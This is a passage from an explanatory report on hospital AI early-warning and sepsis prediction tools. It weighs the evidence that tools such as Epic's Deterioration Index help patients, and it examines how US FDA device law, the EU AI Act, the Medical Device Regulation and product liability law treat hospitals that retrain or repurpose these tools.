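The study's author affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART. This conflict of interest calls for caution about eCART's lead, but it matters less for the comparison between NEWS and Epic's index. Staff could also see the Epic scores during the study, while the researchers calculated NEWS and eCART afterwards, so care prompted by the Epic scores could have made the index look less accurate. Edelson and colleagues found similar results at hospitals with and without mobile alerts, which makes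 a large distortion less likely.

Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to beat NEWS in studies at Michigan and Vanderbilt, which defined deterioration differently. The Vanderbilt study counted calls to rapid response teams, and staff who can see a high score may be more likely to call one. A hospital that wants to predict calls might therefore choose a different score from one that wants to predict deaths.

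The best choice can also depend on which patients the hospital wants to monitor. Yesil (2026), in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, describes a study of more than two million encounters at 15 Danish hospitals. The study compared NEWS with a machine learning model that predicts death within 24 hours. Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 patients than NEWS. Among patients whose NEWS score was already 7 or higher, it identified 78 more per 10,000. The Danish model is not Epic's, but the result suggests that hospitals might do well to keep a simple score for most patients and use a complex one only for the sickest.

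### Stanford's bedside meeting

Stanford Hospital left Epic's deterioration index unchanged but designed a new response to its scores. Staff first tested how well the index predicted deterioration 6 to 18 hours ahead, a shorter horizon than Epic's, in 6,232 of the hospital's own patients. At their chosen threshold of 65, the index had a PPV of 20%, meaning that one in five flags was correct, and it detected 20% of deteriorations.

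The hospital used the flag to start a conversation between nurses and doctors. According to a Stanford handout, the patient's nurse and a second nurse assess the patient. The patient's nurse then speaks with the doctors, in person or by phone, about the nurses' concerns, the likely cause and what to do. No particular treatment is required. In Medical Xpress' *How AI improves physician and nurse collaboration to boost patient care* (2024), a member of the team argued that "the algorithm doesn't have to be perfect for it to be effective".

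*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* measured the effect using regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 64 is probably about as sick as one whose score peaks at 66, but only the second triggers an alert. The researchers fitted one line to the rate of bad outcomes for patients who peaked just below 65 and another for those who peaked just above it. Any sudden drop between the lines at 65 estimates how much the alert and the meeting reduced bad outcomes.

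Of 9,938 patients on four medical units in 2021 and 2022, 963 had a peak score within seven points of the threshold. The rate of bad outcomes (a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest) dropped by 10.4 percentage points at the threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1. There was no such drop among patients whose scores staff had not seen, which suggests that the alert and meeting were responsible.

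The estimate is imprecise, though, and its interval includes zero if the analysis uses patients more than nine points from the threshold. Deaths fell by an estimated 0.4 points, with an interval from a 6.4-point drop to a 5.6-point rise. Calls to the rapid response team could also fall even if patients are no healthier, because a nurse has less reason to call when the alert has already brought a doctor to the bedside. Transfers to intensive care fell by an estimated 7.5 points, which would be harder to explain this way, but that result was not statistically significant on its own.

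### Alerts to rapid response teams

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, sent its alerts to a rapid response team instead of the bedside nurse or attending doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how a committee began testing the index at the system's main hospital in February 2023. The committee adjusted the alerts because they were too sensitive, then sorted scores into green, yellow and red bands, with red starting at 60. The rapid response team gets red alerts by text message, because the committee thought that alerting the nurse or doctor would add work and could delay care. After pilots at four hospitals, RWJBarnabas introduced the alerts systemwide in March 2024.

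RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports a study with Rutgers University, published in *NEJM AI*, of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The comparison group was high-risk patients from before the change. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and rapid response teams attended 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The headline 18% reduction is in the odds of death, after adjustment for differences in risk. Without adjustment, the odds fell by 24%, so roughly a quarter of that fall may reflect differences between the earlier and later patients. An 18% cut in the odds would lower a 23.1% death rate to about 19.8%. That is about 14% fewer deaths, which would still be a large benefit.

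A before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the fall in mortality came from the alerts. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a note from an organisation of nursing leaders, mentions that the health system also introduced a sepsis alert and began reviewing patient deaths in the same two-year period. Either change could have saved lives. The health system was also finishing its move to Epic's record software. If nurses recorded vital signs more often as a result, the index could have picked up more brief abnormal readings and placed patients with milder illness in the high-risk group. The group's death rate would then fall even if no more patients survived, although risk adjustment should remove part of this effect.

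Randomised trials would be more convincing, but there are few. A review cited by the Stanford researchers found only one trial of a warning score that randomised individual patients. That trial sent alerts to a rapid response team, as RWJBarnabas did, and found no significant difference in transfers to intensive care. A larger trial, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. Mortality was 0.55% in the units with the warning system, compared with 0.95% in the others. This trial shows that early warnings can save lives, but it tested a system that analysed nurses' documentation, not Epic's index.

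### The model's share of the benefit

The Stanford and RWJBarnabas studies both tested the model, alert and staff as a package. The RWJBarnabas study's senior author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". The Stanford researchers say they did not measure the score in isolation.

Stanford compared patients who scored just above and just below 65, the threshold for an alert. Their scores were almost the same, so the difference in their outcomes came from what staff did after the alert rather than from the model's accuracy. Neither Stanford nor the MetroHealth trial tested whether a simpler score that triggered the same response would have worked as well.

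Even a perfect bedside meeting can help only patients whom the model flags or staff notice in another way. Edelson and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 65 would have picked up only 30% of deteriorations at their hospitals.

A hospital that wants to copy these results or MetroHealth's therefore needs enough staff to answer the alerts. Even a well-staffed hospital has to consider its other patients, because a team that answers more calls for red-band patients has less time for everyone else.

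### Rationing intensive care beds

Singh and colleagues warned that hospitals short of resources in the pandemic could use the index to allocate them, but did not report any hospital doing so. Even if the index worked well as an alarm, that would not justify using it to allocate care, because the same error does more harm. When an alarm misses a patient, a nurse or doctor can still notice and call for help. If a hospital reserves its intensive care beds for patients above a threshold, a patient whom the index misses may be refused one. At Michigan's threshold of 68.8, about 61% of the Covid-19 patients who deteriorated could have been refused a bed this way.

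The index also predicts who will get worse, when a hospital with one free intensive care bed needs to know who would benefit most from it. The patient with the highest score may have an illness that intensive care can't reverse, while a ventilator might save someone with a lower score. Because admission to intensive care is one of the events that Epic trained the index to predict, the score partly reflects clinicians' past decisions about who should get a bed. If a hospital then admitted patients by score, those admissions would make the index look accurate.

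The score's swings between updates also make it harder to use for rationing beds. A hospital that uses the score as an alarm can respond the first time a patient crosses the threshold. To ration beds, it has to compare patients at a particular moment, and two patients with scores of 64 and 66 could easily switch order 15 minutes later.

Some errors also affect particular groups. At Michigan, patients with chronic lung disease scored higher than others but had no more bad outcomes, while patients with metastatic cancer had more bad outcomes but scored no higher. When the score is used as an alarm, these errors lead to some unnecessary checks and some missed warnings, but when it is used to rank patients for beds, they could put one group ahead of another for no medical reason. Singh and colleagues found no evidence of racial bias, but their sample was too small to rule it out. In *Validation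 of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (2023), Byrd, Southwell and colleagues studied 13,737 patients and found that the index performed worse for those who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

In 2020, Epic described using the index to choose patients to transfer to a hospital with open beds. This use can turn into rationing without any change to the software or the procedure. While beds are plentiful, a patient with a high score gets more care. Once beds run short, each transfer based on the score may take a bed from someone with a lower score.

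## What does US device law allow a hospital to change?

A hospital that starts to ration intensive care beds by a deterioration score does not change the score's intended use under US device law, which depends on the developer's intent. *Meaning of intended uses* (21 CFR 801.4) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Regulators infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken claims, the product's design and how the firm distributes it. Epic's 2020 post promoting the Deterioration Index for Covid-19 patients could therefore count as evidence of an intended use, even if no label mentioned the disease.

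A firm's knowledge that clinicians use its authorised device for an unapproved purpose doesn't by itself give the device a new intended use. But a distributor or seller who intends a different use from the supplier's must provide labelling for that use, which could matter to a hospital that passes a tool on to others.

The FDA authorises a device for a stated use. If a hospital uses an authorised device for something else, the device keeps its authorisation, but the FDA has made no finding about whether it is safe or effective for that purpose.

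### Which decision support software is a device?

Software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease is normally a device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision support software that passes four tests. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 6 and reissued with a minor correction on January 29, explains how the agency interprets those tests. Only the statute and the regulations are legally binding; the guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

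Under the first test, exempt software must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern from a system that takes measurements from the body. The FDA counts repeated measurements as a pattern, so software that analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor fails the test, while software that analyses a single laboratory glucose result passes. The FDA accepts that there is a continuum between the two.

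The second test requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results, or published guidelines. The third requires it to support a health professional's decision or offer recommendations, which the FDA interprets as excluding a specific diagnosis or instruction. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat therefore passes the third test, while a single recommendation fails. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has chosen not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests.

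The fourth test is whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so avoid relying mainly on the software. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the inputs, the algorithm and the validation results. It says software for urgent decisions fails this test because the clinician probably won't have time for the review. It adds that time pressure increases automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, includes this reasoning in full.

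Two of the FDA's examples closely resemble Epic's tools. One is software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional. The FDA classes it as a device because it fails the third and fourth tests. The other analyses hourly heart rate and pulse oximetry (blood oxygen readings from a sensor on the skin) to find patients who are deteriorating. The FDA also classes this as a device and says it fails all four tests.

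Epic's sepsis model matches the sepsis example almost exactly. Its Deterioration Index matches the other example less clearly, because it uses only the latest value of each input. Epic could argue that the index analyses separate readings rather than a pattern, although it recalculates the score every 15 minutes. Even if Epic won that argument, the index wouldn't be exempt, because an alert about a patient who may soon need intensive care still supports an urgent decision.

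If a hospital turns off the alert and shows only the score, the software may still be a device, depending on how far ahead it predicts. In 2022 the FDA said that any risk score for a specific disease failed the third test. It dropped that statement in 2026 and added several risk scores to the software it does not intend to regulate, as the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. One of these predicts future cardiovascular events from measurements such as weight and blood pressure, but the FDA would regulate the same software if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours. A sepsis score that covers only the next few hours is therefore probably still a device without its alert, while a score for the risk of readmission has a better case for not being one. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA has not explained where between these time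 frames it draws the line.

The FDA's position on sepsis alerts is clear, but a court might disagree because the four statutory tests don't mention urgency. According to the law firm Covington, some critics of the 2022 guidance objected to the FDA's limit on time-critical software for this reason. The FDA responded by moving the limit from the third test to the fourth, but it kept the same overall approach and still hasn't defined "time-critical". The FDA's reasoning is plausible, since a nurse with several sick patients can't examine a model's validation data before acting on an alert. A developer could reply that the nurse only needs to see the abnormal readings behind the alert, which takes seconds.

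### Epic's tools and the authorised ones

Neither Epic's sepsis model nor a similar tool from its competitor Cerner had FDA clearance when the 2022 guidance came out, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis Stroke*. Epic's model seems to have remained uncleared until at least May 2026, when Bayesian Health announced the first clearance of any AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis (Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*). A competitor's press release is weak evidence about Epic, but MedCity News (2026) also reports that many AI sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general decision support software.

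The PAIR Center's *A bold first toe into the uncharted waters of evaluating proprietary clinical prediction models* says that the Deterioration Index may meet the criteria for regulation as a device, and that the fate of models released before the FDA published those criteria is uncertain. The FDA has cleared one competing product, eCARTv5, a version of the score that ranked first in the Yale New Haven comparison.

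Software that the FDA hasn't reviewed may still need review. Under the FDA's interpretation of the law, a sepsis alert without clearance is an unauthorised device. The manufacturer, which for Epic's alert is normally Epic, must seek authorisation. Hospitals widely used such alerts before the FDA authorised any sepsis software, and no FDA action against a hospital for doing so had become public.

The FDA gave the first authorisation in 2024, to Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, MedTech Dive reports. The agency used its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. On April 30, 2026, it cleared Bayesian Health's product by the 510(k) route, in which a developer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, here the ImmunoScore. The FDA's clearance letter and summary (2026) show how much the two products differ.

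| | Epic Sepsis Model version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA authorisation | None as of May 2026 | De Novo, 2024 | 510(k), April 2026 |
| Patients | Adults in the emergency department or admitted | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | All adults in the emergency department or admitted |
| Inputs | 66 | 22, plus the culture order | 115 |
| Timing | Every 15 minutes | Once | Within an hour of new data |
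| Output | Score from 0 to 100 | Score and one of four risk categories | A flag, "Sepsis Risk High" |

The ImmunoScore assesses patients whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis. Epic's model, like Bayesian Health's, is meant to find sepsis that nobody suspects yet. If a hospital ran the ImmunoScore on every patient who arrived, it would be using an authorised device on patients outside its authorised use.

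### What an authorisation assures

Bayesian Health tested its device on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. Software screened out patients with no sign of infection and organ damage, and physicians reviewed the remaining records to decide who had sepsis. The device flagged 185 of 233 septic encounters, or 79.4%, and left 89.5% of the others unflagged. The study's target was a 95% confidence interval with its lower end above 80% on both measures, but the interval for septic encounters ran from 74.2% to 84.6%. The FDA cleared the device anyway, based on "the totality of device performance".

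The 79.4% also doesn't show how often the device gives an early warning, because a flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis. The device's inputs include medications, procedures and consult orders, so its predictions could partly reflect what clinicians already suspected, as probably happened with version 1 of Epic's model. The FDA's summary has no separate result for flags raised before clinicians acted.

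Only 221 of the device's 1,895 flags were correct, a PPV of 11.7%. Counting encounters instead of flags, 185 septic and 784 non-septic encounters had at least one flag, a PPV of 19%. Epic's version 2 had a PPV of 13% to 26% after local training. Its sensitivity was lower, but its scores came from before onset. The studies are too different to show which tool is better, so a hospital can't infer from them that the cleared one is more accurate.

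Few authorised AI devices have evidence that they help patients. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study by Abulibdeh and colleagues, who searched trial and publication databases for all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked only 34 to prospective trials, and only three to trials that measured deaths, illness or readmissions. The search may have missed unregistered or poorly labelled trials, but probably too few to change the conclusion. Epic's version 1 had a randomised trial at MetroHealth, although it had no clearance.

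Authorised tools still have advantages that an unreviewed tool may lack. People outside the company examined Bayesian Health's results, and anyone can read that the device missed a target. The developer has to report injuries linked to the device, follow a quality system, and document design changes. The developer also has a plan to monitor performance after sale, investigate any decline, and tell users. Authorisation may also bring a financial benefit, since Bayesian Health (2026) announced in September that Medicare had approved an add-on payment for the device.

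If a hospital retrains the device, the FDA's findings no longer apply to the model it uses on patients, and the developer's monitoring may not detect the new model's faults. A hospital that retrains Epic's version 2 loses neither of these, because the FDA never reviewed that model. It can still lose the benefit of other hospitals' results and whatever its contract with Epic provides. The lack of authorisation removes one argument against changing the tool, but it makes local testing more important, since no regulator has checked the version the hospital started with.

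### Off-label use

Doctors often use authorised products for unapproved purposes, a practice called off-label use. For devices, the main protection for this practice is section 396 of title 21 of the United States Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024). Under it, federal device law does not limit a practitioner's authority to "prescribe or administer any legally marketed device" to a patient for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. If a doctor decides that the Bayesian Health flag might help with a 17-year-old, the FDA can't forbid that use merely because the flag is authorised only for patients aged 18 and over. The FDA can still restrict a device's sale, distribution and labelling, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses still applies.

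This protection fits a hospital's decisions about AI less well than a doctor's decision about one patient. A hospital that switches a tool on for every child in its emergency department makes that choice before a doctor has met the patient. The hospital could reasonably argue that its doctors still decide what to do about each flag, but section 396 refers only to practitioners, so the hospital can't be sure that the protection covers its own policy.

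Section 396 is also limited to "legally marketed" devices. If the FDA is right that a sepsis alert is a device, an alert without the required authorisation might not be legally marketed, and section 396 might not protect its use. If the FDA is wrong and the software is exempt, device law doesn't apply and the doctor needs no protection from it. Section 396 is therefore most useful for tools that already have authorisation.

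Some authorised uses have little evidence behind them. The Bayesian Health device is authorised for adults throughout their stay in acute care, but according to the FDA's summary, nobody has validated it in labour or maternity units, in patients who had surgery in the past 90 minutes, or in trauma patients who are not yet stable.

### Altering the software

Section 396 covers prescribing and administering a device but doesn't mention altering one. The relevant rule on alteration is in the eCFR's *Exemptions for device establishments* (21 CFR 807.65). Device manufacturers normally have to register with the FDA, but paragraph (d) exempts licensed practitioners who "manufacture or otherwise alter devices solely for use in their practice".

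By itself, this is only an exemption from registration. The FDA reads it more broadly in its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which applies to software on any computer despite its title. In the FDA's view, practitioners who alter software solely for their own practice, and do not promote it to others, are not manufacturers, so they do not need to submit the software for review before using it. In the FDA's example, a doctor who builds an app to record patients' heart rhythms is not a manufacturer, even if colleagues in the same group practice also give the app to their patients. The exemption ends if the doctor promotes the app for general use by other physicians.

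The FDA has not clearly resolved whether the regulation exempts hospital data science teams. A large hospital might argue that it is a big group practice whose doctors share a tool. The FDA's example includes telehealth networks, so the doctors need not work in the same building. But the regulation exempts licensed practitioners, while a hospital is an organisation and the people who retrain its models are often data scientists without a medical licence. Paragraph (i) covers hospital personnel whose main responsibility is providing a service with a "previously manufactured device", which sounds more like using a device than rebuilding it. The PAIR Center notes that there are no federal regulatory standards for predictive tools that hospitals develop themselves.

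A separate exemption for custom devices is unlikely to cover a model that scores every patient in a hospital. According to the eCFR's *Exemption from premarket notification*, it applies to a device intended for one named patient or solely for use by a physician or similarly qualified person.

If no exemption applies, the hospital has to consider whether it has become a remanufacturer, meaning anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. A remanufacturer takes on a manufacturer's duties, which can include seeking a new clearance. *Remanufacturing of Medical Devices*, the FDA's 2024 guidance, explains how to judge whether a change is significant. The FDA considers many software changes by anyone other than the original manufacturer likely to count as remanufacturing, but not routine work such as installing the original manufacturer's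 updates. The guidance is mainly about repair and servicing, so applying it to a retrained model takes some interpretation. But retraining is meant to change performance, so a hospital would struggle to argue that successful retraining was not a significant change.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The clearest way to adapt an authorised model is a predetermined change control plan. The developer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises the listed changes in advance. The developer can then make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

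Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan describes the changes the developer intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The plan also has to specify whether each change will be the same everywhere or differ between sites, so it can allow site-specific retraining. For example, a developer might propose to retrain its model on each hospital's records, test it on later patients from the same hospital, and release the local version only if sensitivity and specificity stay above set limits. The device has to remain within its authorised intended use, so a plan to retrain a sepsis model for adults wouldn't normally let the developer turn it into one for children.

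Small hospitals may find such a plan hard to use. In the Bayesian Health study, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity had to be above 80%. Under that limit, a hospital testing its model on 50 septic patients would need the model to catch about 46 of them, or 92%. With even fewer patients, a good local model could fail. A lower limit would let more hospitals take part but also let through more bad models.

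The plan belongs to the developer, so a hospital can't use it to authorise its own changes. The FDA's database lists no authorised plan for the Bayesian Health device (FDA, 2026). If that company wanted to retrain the model for one hospital, it would have to assess whether the change needed a new clearance, and document it either way. Local training is therefore easier to arrange with Epic's unreviewed version 2 than with a cleared competitor. If Epic sought clearance for version 2 and wanted to keep its current local training, it would probably need a plan that covered that training.

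### One hospital, three changes

Suppose a hospital buys an FDA-cleared sepsis tool that scores patients from 0 to 100. The labelling lets users set the alert threshold from 25 to 40, and the developer has no change control plan. The hospital finds that the tool misses too many cases at a threshold of 30.

The hospital first lowers the threshold to 26. The labelling allows this, so it is settled in law that the hospital has neither altered the device nor gone outside its authorised use.

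The hospital then wants a threshold of 15. A doctor who sees a score of 15 and decides to examine the patient is practising medicine, and device law doesn't interfere. The answer is less certain if the hospital reconfigures the software to raise an alert at 15 for everyone. The model, the patients and the purpose stay the same, but the FDA reviewed the tool's performance at higher thresholds, and the lower one could change its sensitivity and specificity a great deal. It is unsettled whether this is off-label use or remanufacturing, and the answer may depend on how much performance changes. Even if the threshold is adjustable, the FDA may not have reviewed every value. Innolitics describes eCARTv5's alert thresholds of 93 and 97 as "default", which suggests they can be changed, but it reports performance figures only for those two.

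Next, the hospital's data scientists retrain the model on local records. They probably don't have to register for the early work, because paragraph (f) of the registration rule exempts people who make devices solely for research, teaching or analysis and don't distribute them commercially. A silent trial would fit that description reasonably well, though the FDA warns that research involving human subjects may fall under its rules for investigational devices.

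Once staff start treating patients according to the retrained model's alerts, the research exemption no longer applies. The hospital has probably remanufactured the device, unless it can rely on the exemption for practitioners who alter devices for their own practice. Whether that exemption applies is the least settled part of the case, but the hospital's argument would be stronger if its own doctors directed the retraining and only their patients were affected. Responsibility would be clearer if the developer did the retraining instead, but the developer might need a new clearance if no plan covers the retraining.

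Finally, the hospital shares the retrained model. If the recipient belongs to the same health system, the transfer is not commercial distribution, because the eCFR's *Definitions* (21 CFR 807.3) exclude transfers between establishments of the same parent company or its affiliates. That exclusion doesn't settle whether doctors at both hospitals belong to one "practice". If the hospital sells the model or advertises it to other health systems, it becomes a manufacturer under the FDA's policy and would need clearance for a sepsis alert, assuming the FDA is right that such an alert is a device.

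Giving the model to one unrelated hospital for free falls between these cases. Commercial distribution covers devices held or offered for sale, so a gift may not qualify. But the practitioner exemption covers only alterations "solely" for the practitioner's own practice, which doesn't include another hospital's patients. The second hospital's doctors have altered nothing, but they are using a version of the device that the FDA never cleared, so they may not be able to rely on the protection for off-label use of a legally marketed device.

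## Who is responsible once a deployer has changed the tool?

If a retrained sepsis model misses a case and the patient dies, the family may sue the hospital, the developer or both. In the United States, FDA rules determine which changes need a new authorisation, but who pays depends mostly on state injury law and the contract between the hospital and the developer. The European Union's AI Act lists the changes that make a hospital take on the developer's legal duties.

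### The duty to follow instructions

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses a high-risk AI system must take measures to ensure that it follows the instructions of the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". The hospital must also monitor how the system works, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. If the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and representative enough for the system's intended purpose.

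If a hospital has reason to think that following the instructions may put patients at risk, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and suspend the system. A hospital that finds its sepsis model misses most local cases could therefore break the law by using it as before. But Article 26 doesn't give the hospital permission to repair the model. It can use any other setting that the instructions allow, ask the developer for a fix, or stop using the model.

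The Act takes its idea of risk from EU product safety law, which covers harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. All prediction models miss some cases, so a sensitivity of 60% wouldn't by itself amount to such a risk, but a sensitivity far below the developer's stated figure might. Suspending a tool can also harm patients. MetroHealth's alerts led to faster treatment even though the model behind them had predicted poorly elsewhere. A hospital in that position could argue that a tool with a net benefit doesn't present an unacceptable risk, but Article 26 doesn't explicitly provide for weighing benefit against risk.

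These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) now gives two start dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. A sepsis alert would normally have the later date, because EU device law requires an outside assessment of most software that informs treatment, and the AI Act classes such devices as high-risk. Annex III includes emergency triage systems, so a tool that decides which emergency patients staff see first may have the earlier date. The list of duties could also shrink, because the amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), provides for the Commission to limit them where device law already gives equivalent protection.

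Older systems are largely exempt unless their design changes significantly after a cut-off date. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) put the cut-off at 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to start. A hospital that retrains an exempt model could therefore bring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

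### When a hospital becomes the provider

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a substantial modification to one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Substantial modification matters most for a sepsis alert, which would normally be high-risk from the start.

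The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change after the system's release that the developer did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements, which include accuracy, data quality and human oversight, or alter the system's intended purpose.

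Whether retraining counts as a substantial modification therefore depends partly on what the developer assessed. If the developer plans for local training, tests the procedure and sets limits on the results, a hospital that stays within those limits probably hasn't made one. If the developer assessed only one fixed model, the same retraining probably makes the hospital the provider. Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that developers can choose how broad to make the first assessment, and so how much of the later burden falls on their customers.

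Smaller changes are harder to classify. In one of Schnurr's examples, an employer uses the vendor's settings to lower the cut-off and adjust the weights in a recruitment tool. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr leaves that case open, along with routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind, and asks for official lists of changes that do and don't count. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes Schnurr's paper. Companies like these would benefit from a narrow definition, but it is still unclear which changes count. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 but doesn't seem to have published any as of early December 2026.

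Until then, the likely answers for a high-risk sepsis tool are as follows.

| Change by the hospital | Does the hospital become the provider? |
|---|---|
| Moves the threshold within the range in the instructions | Probably not, if the developer assessed the whole range |
| Moves the threshold outside that range | Unsettled; may depend on how much accuracy changes |
| Retrains the model within a plan the developer assessed | Probably not |
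| Retrains the model without such a plan | Probably |
| Uses an adult tool on children without altering the software | Unsettled, but it breaches the duty to follow instructions |
| Removes the clinician's check | Probably, because human oversight is one of the requirements |
| Switches the tool off | No |

A hospital that becomes the provider needs a new conformity assessment, technical documentation, a quality management system and a way to monitor the model. It doesn't have to repeat tests on parts that its change didn't affect, according to the EU product guidance that Schnurr cites. But few hospitals could meet these requirements without the developer's help, because they often can't see how the original model works.

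The July 2026 amendments strengthened the developer's duty to help. The original developer stops being the provider of that particular system, but where relevant it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. A developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception appears not to help the developer of a sepsis alert that is already high-risk.

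Under the Act, a dangerous change could also happen without anyone becoming a new provider. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one tool to estimate risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second tool's alert threshold depends on the first tool's score. The first tool's developer then recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance. Each tool may still comply on its own, but the second now receives scores unlike those its developer tested it on and may miss more patients. The hospital changed neither tool, but it connected them and may be the only organisation able to notice the problem.

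### Changing a medical device in Europe

Until the AI Act's high-risk rules start, the main safety law for a hospital that alters an authorised sepsis tool is the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which has applied since 2021. Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market, or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance, takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The test for modifications is stricter than the AI Act's because the change only has to be capable of affecting compliance, and Article 16 has no explicit exception for changes the developer foresaw.

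The regulation makes an exception for adapting a device to an individual patient without changing its purpose, but this doesn't fit a model that scores patients across a whole hospital. The regulation leaves the delivery of medical care to national law, including a doctor's off-label decision about one patient.

Article 5(5) also allows a health institution, such as a hospital, to make and use its own devices without going through the full process for commercial products, as long as it does not do so on an industrial scale. It still has to meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, run a quality management system, publish a declaration about the device and review experience from clinical use. It can't transfer the device to another legal entity. It must also justify why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs at the appropriate level of performance.

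That last condition makes local evidence important. A hospital that wants to run its own version of a sepsis model has to explain why the available products are inadequate for its patients, and this will get harder as more authorised products reach the market. The regulation's preamble mentions modifying devices in-house as well as making them, which helps a hospital that retrains a purchased model. It is less clear how much a hospital must change before it has "manufactured" a device of its own.

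The in-house route could also affect the hospital's status under the AI Act. A device counts as high-risk partly because it needs an outside assessment, and in-house devices don't need one. So a hospital might argue that its model isn't high-risk, unless the model is a triage tool covered by Annex III. Regulators may not accept this argument if the hospital has only retrained a commercial product that was already high-risk.

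### Compensation under EU product law

The Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act mainly regulate safety, so a patient seeking compensation usually has to rely on other laws. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. That leaves national negligence law and the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026.

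The directive explicitly treats software as a product. A patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. These rules could matter a great deal when the model's weights are secret.

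One missed case doesn't prove that a tool is defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, taking into account its instructions and foreseeable uses. If a developer clearly states that its tool catches 60% of sepsis cases, and it does, a patient whose sepsis it missed will have to show more than the miss itself to establish a defect.

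Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. The directive relies first on product safety law to define "substantial". A hospital that becomes the provider under the AI Act may therefore also become liable as a manufacturer.

The developer's consent can change who is liable, because a manufacturer's control includes modifications it authorises. A European hospital that retrained a model on its developer's advice, as Epic's customers do with version 2, could argue that the retrained model was still under the developer's control. A hospital that retrained a model against the developer's instructions couldn't argue this. It would need another defence against liability as a manufacturer, such as showing that the defect was in a part its change hadn't affected.

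It is unclear whether a hospital that uses a modified model only on its own wards has put it into service. That means using it in the course of a commercial activity, and a public hospital might deny that it is engaged in one. The directive's preamble treats software as entering service again when an update substantially modifies it, which favours the patient. National courts will have to decide how far that extends.

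A patient can also sue more than one organisation. If a defective model and a careless hospital both contributed to the injury, the hospital's fault doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient. The developer and the hospital can then argue over how to split the compensation, but no contract between them can take away the patient's claim.

### Negligence in the United States

In a US negligence case, the patient must show that the hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this caused an injury. A hospital is generally liable for its employees' negligence. In many states, it can also be liable for its own poor choice of equipment or policies.

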